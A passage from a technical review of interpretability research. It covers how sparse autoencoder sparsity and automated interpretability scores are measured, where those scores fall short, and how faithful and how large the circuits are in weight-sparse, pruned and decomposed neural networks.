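In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from how much the latents' directions overlap, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that tests how well a few latents can identify a concept. Public SAEs often have an L0 under 100, even for large models,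 so many may be too sparse.

The estimate is rough. Some of the curves have a long flat stretch, which makes it easier to rule out an L0 that is far too low than to find the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely, so a single value may not suit the whole dictionary. In the first-letter experiments, values much lower than 200 worked better. But in both studies, increasing sparsity helped only up to a point, after which the latents became worse at identifying concepts.

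### How automated interpretability scores work

Researchers rarely have true features to compare with, so they usually judge an SAE by its automated interpretability score. As in the earlier tests of neurons, a language model describes what activates a latent, and the same or another model uses the description to make predictions about new passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three kinds of test:

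- In simulation, the model predicts how active the latent is on each word, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent.

Researchers average the results over a sample of latents, often about 100 out of tens of thousands. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so detection and fuzzing are more common.

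These tests come closer to measuring comprehension than L0 does, because a reader has to predict something. But the reader is a language model, and the choice of passages affects what the test can detect. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, found that scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating passages. The SAE's latents still scored better than the alternatives the paper tested.

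Random text is also a poor test of a description when the latent is rarely active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only one word in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 words has a 90% chance of containing no example. A description that mentions only Socrates would then get a perfect score, as would any other description that leads the model to predict no activation on every word.

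Absorption is hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a tenth of all words start with S and the "starts with S" latent does not activate on 5% of those. Among randomly chosen words on which the latent is inactive, only about one in 180 starts with S. The description is wrong about that word and right about the others, so the score hardly changes.

An average over latents or neurons also reveals little about features that none of them shows clearly. Anthropic ran into this in 2022 with softmax linear units, an activation function intended to make the neurons of language models easier to read. The function multiplies each value by a weight that depends on how large it is compared with the others:

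$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With four neurons, the function turns a feature on a single neuron, (3, 0, 0, 0), into (2.6, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 87% of its length. A feature of the same length spread evenly, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), keeps only 25%. This favours features that sit on single neurons, and people who inspected the neurons did find more of them interpretable. But to avoid losing performance, Anthropic had added a step that rescales the layer's output, and this step could restore a spread-out feature after the function shrank it. Anthropic concluded that the design might be hiding some features while making others easier to see.

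### SAEs on networks with random weights

If a high score shows that an SAE has found concepts the network learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should get a low score. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before any training, and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

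The control scored close to chance, as expected, but the SAEs for the random networks often scored about as well as those for the trained ones. This was clearest in the largest models; in the smallest, their scores were noticeably lower. Reconstruction error and other standard measures were often similar too.

A random network still produces related activations each time it receives the same word, and language is already sparse because most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about it. A description of such a latent, such as "responds to the word *because*", is easy to write and test.

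To see whether the latents were of this kind, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests that the latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. So SAEs do learn different kinds of latents from trained networks, but the automated score doesn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier research on chess-playing models, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

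Gao's argument from the many recognisable concepts that SAEs found is weaker because some of these concepts would probably have turned up in a network with random weights. To support Gao's conclusion, researchers would need to show that SAEs find more concepts, or more abstract ones, in trained networks than in random ones. The measurements of spread are a first step towards showing this.

This objection applies less to the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, because both of their models had been trained. They found that a language model's descriptions predicted neurons' activity better in a sparse model than in a dense one. But a model can also score well if many of its neurons respond to single words, so it would help to know how abstract the neurons were in each model.

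### Interpretability scores and usefulness

Understanding a network should help people do things such as control its behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. To steer a model towards cake, for example, a researcher would strengthen a latent that responds to text about cake.

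The study covered 90 SAEs trained on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model gave the steered text three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is low if any of them is low.

Across all 90 SAEs, the Kendall correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30. If we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the higher interpretability score is better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation depended on how sparse the SAEs were:

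| Approximate L0 | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

With only 15 SAEs at each level, only the first of these correlations is statistically significant. Still, the trend somewhat favours sparsity, since the score was most informative about the sparsest SAEs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best by strengthening each one and measuring how much the model's confidence about the next word changed. Selecting latents this way improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

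This weak correlation means that people who want to control a model can't rely on the interpretability score to choose an SAE. The score may still measure legibility. A latent might detect cake perfectly but have little influence on what the model writes next, so a person could understand it well and still find it useless for steering.

### The most active latents

Automated scores usually give every latent equal weight, although some are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by dominance, the share of the SAE's total activation that a latent accounts for on an average input. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 latents.

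They also changed the test so that their language model reads a description and ranks three passages by the latent's activation, which is low on one, medium on another and high on the third. Random guessing gives the right order one time in six. Because every question includes a passage with high activation, a description can't succeed by predicting no activation.

For the most dominant quarter of latents, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs, and it remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions and when they compared latents that were active equally often. It also appeared in artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and didn't need a language model as judge. A reader short of time would probably start with the most active latents, which are slightly harder to describe.

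The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent.

Some redundant latents split one concept by context, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. An SAE might have one latent for colour in sentences about women and another for colour in other sentences. Zhang and Wang found a real case in an SAE for a small Pythia model, where one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but adding either one's direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on the model's output.

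Neither L0 nor L1 discourages sharding. If two latents have the same direction and are never active together, the penalty on each input is exactly what it would be with one latent. Sharding can even make an SAE look better by reducing the number of latents that are never active. But someone who wants to know when the model represents colour has to find every latent that the concept is split across. With absorption, the reader instead has one latent that seems to cover the whole concept but covers only part of it.

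In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs tended to concentrate their activation in fewer latents for 17 of the 18 combinations of design and dictionary size that Zhang and Wang examined. They suggest that training may partly satisfy the sparsity constraint by silencing minor latents, without separating the major ones into clearer parts. The evidence is only correlational. Two of the seven designs had no significant gap between dominant latents and the rest, and Zhang and Wang think this might be because those SAEs happened to have a high L0.

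### A benchmark that includes sparsity

A benchmark can't test whether sparsity makes an SAE more interpretable if sparsity is part of its definition of interpretability. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a score that doesn't need a language model as judge. They wrote 5,000 pairs of stories using GPT-4.1, each pair describing a subject and its opposite, such as a powerful computer and a useless device. The contrast score *C* is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories. The independence score *I* is the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the stories. The final score is

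$$C+I-0.25\,S$$

They call *S* sparsity, but it appears to rise with the number of active latents, so subtracting it rewards sparser SAEs.

If two SAEs have the same *C* and *I*, the sparser one always gets the higher score. The formula therefore links sparsity to the final score even if sparsity is unrelated to *C* + *I*. For example, when *S* and *C* + *I* are unrelated but vary equally, the final score and *S* have a correlation of −0.24. Gulko and colleagues report that their score falls as *S* rises, but the formula itself produces part of that decline.

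Gulko and colleagues tried several weights for *S* and kept the one whose scores agreed best with SAEBench, an established benchmark that does use a language model as judge. Across 48 SAEs, the rank correlation with SAEBench was 0.55 without *S* and 0.71 with it. This suggests that sparser SAEs probably get better automated scores on SAEBench, but the evidence is limited to that benchmark, and the weight was chosen using the same 48 SAEs.

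### Where sparser SAEs score better

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Top-k SAEs trained on Gemma-2 2B with 32 active latents got higher detection scores than those with 128. The same was true of a variant that applies the limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each one.

This is hard to reconcile with an ideal L0 of around 200 for the same model, unless the two methods measure different things, which they probably do. Detection tests whether a short description identifies the passages that activate a latent, and a narrow latent is easier to describe. The benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used tests whether a latent activates on all the cases of a concept that it should. A "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short" loses points only on that benchmark.

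An extreme case suggests that a method can score well for the wrong reason. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) mentions an earlier study of vision models in which k-means clustering beat SAEs on numerical measures of interpretability. K-means assigns each input to a single cluster, so it amounts to an SAE with an L0 of 1. Each cluster may be easy to recognise, but an image of a red car on a beach belongs to only one, so the reader doesn't learn that the network represents red, cars and beaches separately.

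### Dictionaries with an order

Several newer designs change what the SAE has to achieve at a given level of sparsity. Balagansky and colleagues propose HierarchicalTopK, which keeps up to *k* latents, as a top-k SAE does, but also has to reconstruct the input from the strongest latent alone, from the strongest two, and so on. Its loss is the average of these reconstruction errors. Ordinary SAEs have lower detection scores at 128 active latents, but HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same with 128 as with 32, so having more active latents doesn't seem to inevitably lower the score.

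A Matryoshka SAE puts its dictionary in a fixed order by training nested groups of latents. A small first group, a larger group that contains it, and the whole dictionary must each reconstruct the input as well as they can without the remaining latents. The ordered SAE that recovered more of the true features in the test by Wang, Quach and colleagues uses a similar idea.

Nesting can remove the incentive for absorption. Suppose the general latent *p* is in the first group and the specific latent is in a later one. On the input *p* + *c*, the first group's squared error is 1 if the general latent is active, because only *c* is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore adds *w*, the weight on the first group's error, to the reconstruction loss and reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is more than about 1.7 times *w*. If both latents are in the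 same group, nesting doesn't change the incentive.

Gulko and colleagues note that Matryoshka SAEs rank as the strongest design on SAEBench. But in Zhang and Wang's evaluation, the most dominant quarter of latents in Matryoshka SAEs scored 61.6%, while the other three quarters scored between 64.5% and 66.5%.

The encoder may also cause some of the errors. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder, which does one round of multiplication and then applies a fixed function, can't recover every sparse combination of features, even when recovery is possible in principle. In their experiments on GPT-2, a more elaborate encoder produced more interpretable latents. Changing the encoder might therefore fix part of the problem without any change to the sparsity penalty.

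Although HierarchicalTopK resembles a Matryoshka SAE, it should have the opposite effect on absorption, because it orders latents by their strength on each input rather than by a fixed rank. For example, with *k* = 2 and the input *p* + *c*, the true dictionary leaves an error of 1 when only the strongest latent is used and 0 when both are used, for an average of 0.5. The merged latent leaves no error in either case. An ordinary top-k SAE with the same limit would have no error with either dictionary, so HierarchicalTopK may encourage absorption in cases where the ordinary top-k objective doesn't favor it. Balagansky and colleagues didn't measure absorption, and their detection scores probably wouldn't have revealed it. They call for user studies to check whether the automated scores agree with people's judgement.

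## What sparsity and size penalties do to circuits

An SAE lists a model's features but doesn't show how the model computes them. Explaining why a model gave an answer also requires tracing how its parts affect one another. That means reading weights, and an ordinary network has far too many to read. Gao and colleagues pushed for simplicity by capping the number of nonzero weights while training the model, then penalising the number of parts in the circuits they extracted from it. Later work has found more problems with the extraction than with the training.

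### Capping the weights

The models are small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix, up to a cap, and set the others to zero. Suppose a matrix contains 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cap is two. The 0.3 and the 0.1 become zero, but they still receive updates, so either can become nonzero again if an update makes its magnitude larger than that of one of the weights that were kept. An L1 penalty would also pull the 0.9 and the −0.5 towards zero, which the cap doesn't do.

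The cap tightens gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it leaves about one weight in 1,000 nonzero. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising a smooth approximation of L0 instead, and those models predicted slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

In a model of fixed size, a tighter cap on nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model under the same cap improved both, probably because each neuron then has fewer connections. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

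### From a model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it has to follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with `+=` if it was defined as a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They divided the model into very small nodes. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that all the layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To delete a node, they froze it at its average value over the training text, which researchers call mean ablation. The search minimises

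$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\times(\text{number of nodes kept})$$

and then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The result depends heavily on the search's settings, so they ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task.

The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size means that the sparse model's circuits had, on average, one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, deleting only the circuit's nodes and leaving everything else in place, which badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

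### Closing a string

The simplest circuit they describe picks the quotation mark that closes a string. It relies on an attention head, which lets a token collect information from earlier tokens. The collecting token has a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

In the model's first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote, whether single or double. Another neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it always attends to an opening quote.

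Suppose the opening quote gets a match score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. The head weights tokens in proportion to *e* raised to their score, so the quote receives

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+20}=\frac{403}{423}\approx 95\%$$

of the attention. If the quote types are +1 and −1, the last token receives about 0.95 after a double quote and −0.95 after a single one, and the sign decides the prediction.

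The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so a reader can check it by hand, which is rare for anything inside a language model. Gao and colleagues also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value across all the training text raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did, so the claim is close but not exact.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. An attention head then predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

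Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the list's length. With a threshold of 0.07, for example, the model correctly classifies a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens, which averages 0.05, and a nested list with two, which averages 0.10. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted and found this dilution failure. They also predicted from the same circuit that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, to 0.10 in this example, and make the list look nested. When they tested this, the model did predict two closing brackets.

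These predictions are the best evidence that reading a sparse circuit produces understanding, because they concern inputs that nobody used to find the circuit. But the people who read the circuit had also built the model, and they chose which predictions to test. Nobody checked whether people who had only watched the model's behaviour would have found the same failures. Someone who tried a few long lists might well have noticed the dilution.

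### Connections outside the diagram

Even in the three simple-looking circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand, the parts have connections that the diagrams leave out:

| Circuit | Main parts | Connections to the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without knowing the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | They are optimistic |
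| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | It would probably be difficult |

Researchers can ignore 32 of the 41 connections when they study the task that led them to the string circuit, but an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has to work out what all 41 do. The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but there are 1,500 connections between the circuit's channels and the parts left out.

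Only some nodes in the string circuit had the same meaning throughout the training text. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues often found a concept spread over several nodes that also served other purposes, though much less than in dense models.

### What the edge count measures

The cap lowers a circuit's edge count even if the nodes stay the same. If 50 nodes each read from 50 others in a dense model, they have 2,500 edges. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero and the nonzero ones fall at random, the same nodes have about 25 edges. The reader has fewer connections to trace but still has to understand every node. Leo Gao acknowledges in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits if we take the neurons and shared channels as the features.

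Still, the sixteenfold reduction doesn't come only from measuring circuits in units that the cap directly limits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on small models trained on children's stories and measured circuits in nodes, which the cap doesn't limit directly. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

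Gao and colleagues also tried a measure that didn't favour sparser weights. They restricted every node in a circuit to two values and measured how much the task loss rose. If the loss barely rises, a reader needs to know only when each node is on, not how strongly. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but their nodes generally worked less well with two values. The results were noisy, but they suggest that tightening the cap on nonzero weights can make a circuit simpler in one respect and more complicated in another.

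Gao and colleagues accept that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability, and suggest basing a better metric on what they learned from reading circuits by hand.

### Merging nodes and freezing them

Some of the simplicity comes from edits made by the person interpreting the circuit. Gao and colleagues got a clean description of the bracket counter by removing a few nodes that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. They warn that such edits can hide superposition.

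Suppose one node carries *x* + *y*, another carries *x* − *y*, and a later layer adds them. In every example of the task *y* is zero, so both nodes carry *x*, and replacing their sum with twice the first node doesn't change the result. In other text *y* may matter, and the model can recover it from the difference between the nodes, but a description that merges them leaves *y* out.

To guard against this, Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's contribution to the bracket count with a multiple of an earlier layer's contribution, and ran the model on its general training text. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. So the layer's contribution was mostly redundant, as they thought, but the earlier layer doesn't account for about a sixth of its effect on the loss.

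Mean ablation has a related weakness. Suppose the correct answer depends on a signal of +0.5, and two other nodes add noise that always cancels because one is +1 whenever the other is −1. Freezing both at their average of zero leaves the signal intact, so the search can drop them as irrelevant. A stricter test gives each dropped node its value from a separate, randomly chosen text. The noise then doesn't always cancel, and a quarter of the time it adds up to −2 and reverses the answer.

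That stricter test is part of causal scrubbing, which checks whether an explanation holds up when researchers swap values that it treats as interchangeable or irrelevant. Gao and colleagues found that this test was much harder for their circuits to pass than mean ablation was. They argue that freezing nodes is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better, since it puts the model in a state that never occurs in training. But a search that compares huge numbers of circuits can find ones that freezing makes look better.

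### Circuits that do something else

Drori tested the same circuit search on a task the model had no reason to learn. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. It needed about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she".

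The extra 20 nodes are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that a circuit for a real ability is easier to find. But a 30-node circuit is still small enough to look like a neat explanation. There are more than 10<sup>87</sup> ways to choose 30 nodes from a network of 10,000, and choosing which nodes to freeze can create a new behaviour instead of revealing an existing one.

Circuits for real tasks also misrepresented the model. In one, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, while in the full model it focused on the name. The circuit worked only because it kept just the channels that respond to names, so an even average still picked out the name. In another, a node that responded positively to male names in the full model responded negatively to female names after the search removed everything around it.

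Drori's clearest test involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, so a sound circuit would look up Leo's gender. But in every sentence used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by looking up Mia's gender and choosing the opposite. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender, and the full model was right about 81% of the time on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of Drori's 100 search runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of those found only a circuit that chose the opposite of the second person's gender.

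Someone who read one of these circuits perfectly would predict the model correctly about 89% of the time on the original kind of sentence but 19% of the time on the new kind, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of the problem is a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose the full model's activations are 1 in the direction of the right answer and 10 in an unrelated direction. Rescaling them to length one leaves about 0.1 in the direction of the right answer. A circuit that keeps a tenth of the first activation and none of the second has activations of 0.1 and 0, which the same step turns into 1 and 0. The circuit's output is then far more confident than the model's, even though the circuit started with less evidence for the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's value, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These circuits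 generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

Optimisation pressure on circuit size directly influenced how Drori deleted nodes. Drori froze them at zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter, however, had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't simply search for the smallest circuit with the lowest loss, because the resulting explanations may be appealing but wrong.

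Another commenter, who ran into the same problem with a different method, suggests a harder test. An adversary chooses which of the dropped nodes to freeze, trying to make the circuit fail. In the example with cancelling noise, the adversary would freeze only one of the two nodes, and the circuit's answer would be wrong half the time.

Drori says these results are about the search and aren't evidence against training with sparse weights. Someone still has to check whether sparse models keep their advantage when the search has to find faithful circuits. If a faithful circuit for choosing a pronoun needs 100 nodes, the sixteenfold figure may change a lot.

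Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, and their circuits show a milder form of the problem. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. They found 11 neurons that reproduce 95% of that probability, including one that responds to a character's hunger. But when they removed these neurons, the model still gave "eat" a probability of about 20%. The model has other routes to the answer that the circuit doesn't contain, so a reader who expected it to fail without these neurons would sometimes be wrong.

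### Removing weights after training

If sparse weights make a model easier to understand, the simplest approach would be to delete most of the weights from an ordinary trained model. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, long before weight-sparse language models. Deleting unnecessary weights might have exposed a simpler mechanism, or it might have forced the smaller network to squeeze its concepts together, making it harder to read.

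In one study, researchers repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained it from an early point in training. They compared where each unit activated in an image with regions that people had labelled as, for example, a texture or an object. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until roughly 83% of the weights had been removed, and then fell along with accuracy.

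Their measure covered single units, so it couldn't detect whether the circuits connecting them had become simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, examined such circuits in vision transformers, which are image classifiers of a newer design. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang found a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class. Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well, and limited the rescaling effect Drori described.

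| Weights removed | Weights in the circuit, compared with the original model | Share of all nodes in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.0% |
| 70% | about 1/3 | 15.8% |
| 90% | about 1/9 | 15.8% |

Pruning made decisions up to nine times simpler by weight count but slightly more complicated by node count. The circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did. A circuit with 15% of the nodes would still contain about 11,000 of them, too many for anyone to read.

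These circuits can be faithful enough to guide a repair even when they are far too large to read. When Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without any retraining, accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

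Zhang explains the difference from Gao and colleagues' results by arguing that a network can organise its computation around sparsity if it is sparse while it learns, whereas pruning deletes weights from a computation already organised in a dense way. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test this explanation, but Zhang hasn't done that.

### Rewriting the weights instead

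In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a trained model and approximate each weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two sparse matrices. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 connections, but it equals a column of four ones multiplied by a row of four ones. One new unit between the inputs and outputs, with four connections on each side, can therefore replace the 16 connections with eight. The new units serve as the parts of a circuit.

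In tests on several models with up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one matrix at a time, the method needed fewer connections than its main rivals to reproduce a behaviour. Splitting the same matrix exactly into dense factors required more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from adding units in the middle.

They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and compared the result with a model that they had trained with sparse weights from the start:

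| | Rewritten GPT-2 Small | Trained with sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in the matrices | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 21 million tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The text count for the rewritten model excludes GPT-2's original training. Circuit sizes were broadly similar on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the model trained with sparse weights barely changed or even improved its performance, so the search had not found parts that the model needed. But about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so this is a weak test of their approach.

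Yan and colleagues labelled only six of the new units, all in a circuit that compares numbers. They used text unrelated to the task, and linked four of the six to numbers, quantities or measurements. Their main comparison was based on the number of units and connections, which the method was designed to reduce, and it involved no human readers.

Changing a model to make it readable may also change how it works, so an explanation of the new model may not apply to the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compared the attention heads that mattered most in GPT-2 before and after making its attention sparse. The two sets overlapped more than chance would predict, but only partly. The extra training had created some new pathways, as expected, since it was meant to simplify the computation. An auditor could therefore use the sparse version if a company deploys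 it, but not rely on it to explain the original.

Gao and colleagues try to deal with this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that predicts whether a line ends in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, but they test the sparse explanation against the dense model's behaviour.

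### Training for separate modules

Separate modules could also make a network easier to read, because a person could study one at a time. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) found that ordinary trained networks do not divide well into separate clusters. They added an "enmeshment loss" that discourages clusters from interacting. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they report that the clusters learned different, smaller circuits for the classes. They used automated measures, so this too is evidence about the size and separation of circuits, not about how easily people can read them.

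A network can score perfectly on separation without having useful modules. For example, one cluster could collect half the evidence for every class and the other the rest, with the model adding their results at the end. The clusters would never interact, but anyone who wanted to know how the model recognises a cat would have to read both. Something like this may have happened in a 2025 follow-up by Golechha and others, which, according to Zhang, again found smaller circuits but clusters no more specialised in particular classes than before.

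Pruning gives a similar result. Zhang measured how cleanly a model's weights divide into groups, compared with the same weights shuffled at random. Removing 90% of the weights nearly quadrupled this score, yet the circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as in the original model.

### Testing one weight at a time

The study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids the problems with circuit extraction, because they tested single weights on general text, with no task and no search for a small circuit. Their fairest comparison used Drori's models. For each weight, they kept the best of up to 100 descriptions that a language model wrote. Some descriptions will win by luck, so they repeated the test on new text:

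| Share of nonzero weights that passed | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| On the text used to write the description | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| On new text | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| Reliably across ten samples of new text | 9.6% | 1.5% |

Stricter testing removed over half of the sparse model's successes and almost nine-tenths of the dense model's. A comparison using only the original text would have greatly understated the benefit of sparsity. These results are better evidence for training with sparse weights than the circuit sizes are, because neither training nor the test directly rewarded weights for having a short description.

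The individual weights also show detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers through nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", and some of its weights reduce its response to "thought" and "believed".

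A weight's score can depend heavily on what its description is allowed to refer to. One weight in the circuit for closing strings makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Descriptions that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98, far below the passing mark of 0.75, because a quote mark alone may open a string or close it. Allowing the description to refer to the eight preceding tokens raised the score to 0.83. Some of the other weights that failed may also have simple roles that the permitted descriptions couldn't express.

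These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the answer. Most are also very simple, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to increase the share of weights that pass. Training might then favour weights that respond to single words, because those weights are the easiest to describe, even if the model as a whole became no easier to predict.

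### Dense models as a moving comparison

All the comparisons between sparse and dense models depend on how well researchers can read the dense ones. Gao and colleagues applied the same search to both, using individual neurons and channels as parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE latents. Sparse training may still give much smaller circuits than their method would find in dense models, but nobody has compared the two on the same tasks.

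If better tools narrow the gap, the extra compute for sparse training will be harder to justify. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but scattered nonzero weights require its more flexible circuits, which can do only about 60 trillion.

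Sparse activations seem to require less of a tradeoff, at least in small models. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons. They estimate that cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 does not reduce accuracy if the layers are made about 2.3 times as wide. Even their largest models are tiny, and they have not shown that the neurons would stay as easy to interpret in a model that has to learn much more.

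Even with enough compute, circuit size would be a problem. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, because each node is so small. They also accept that such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a penalty on size would either stop the model from learning the behaviour or leave it with a circuit that is still too big to read.

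## Better scores, and a test of whether a score survives

L0, L1 and edge counts each leave out something a reader has to deal with, such as the size of the dictionary or the parts outside the circuit. Training can then lower the score by moving the difficulty into whatever the score leaves out. Several research groups have proposed scores that leave out less.

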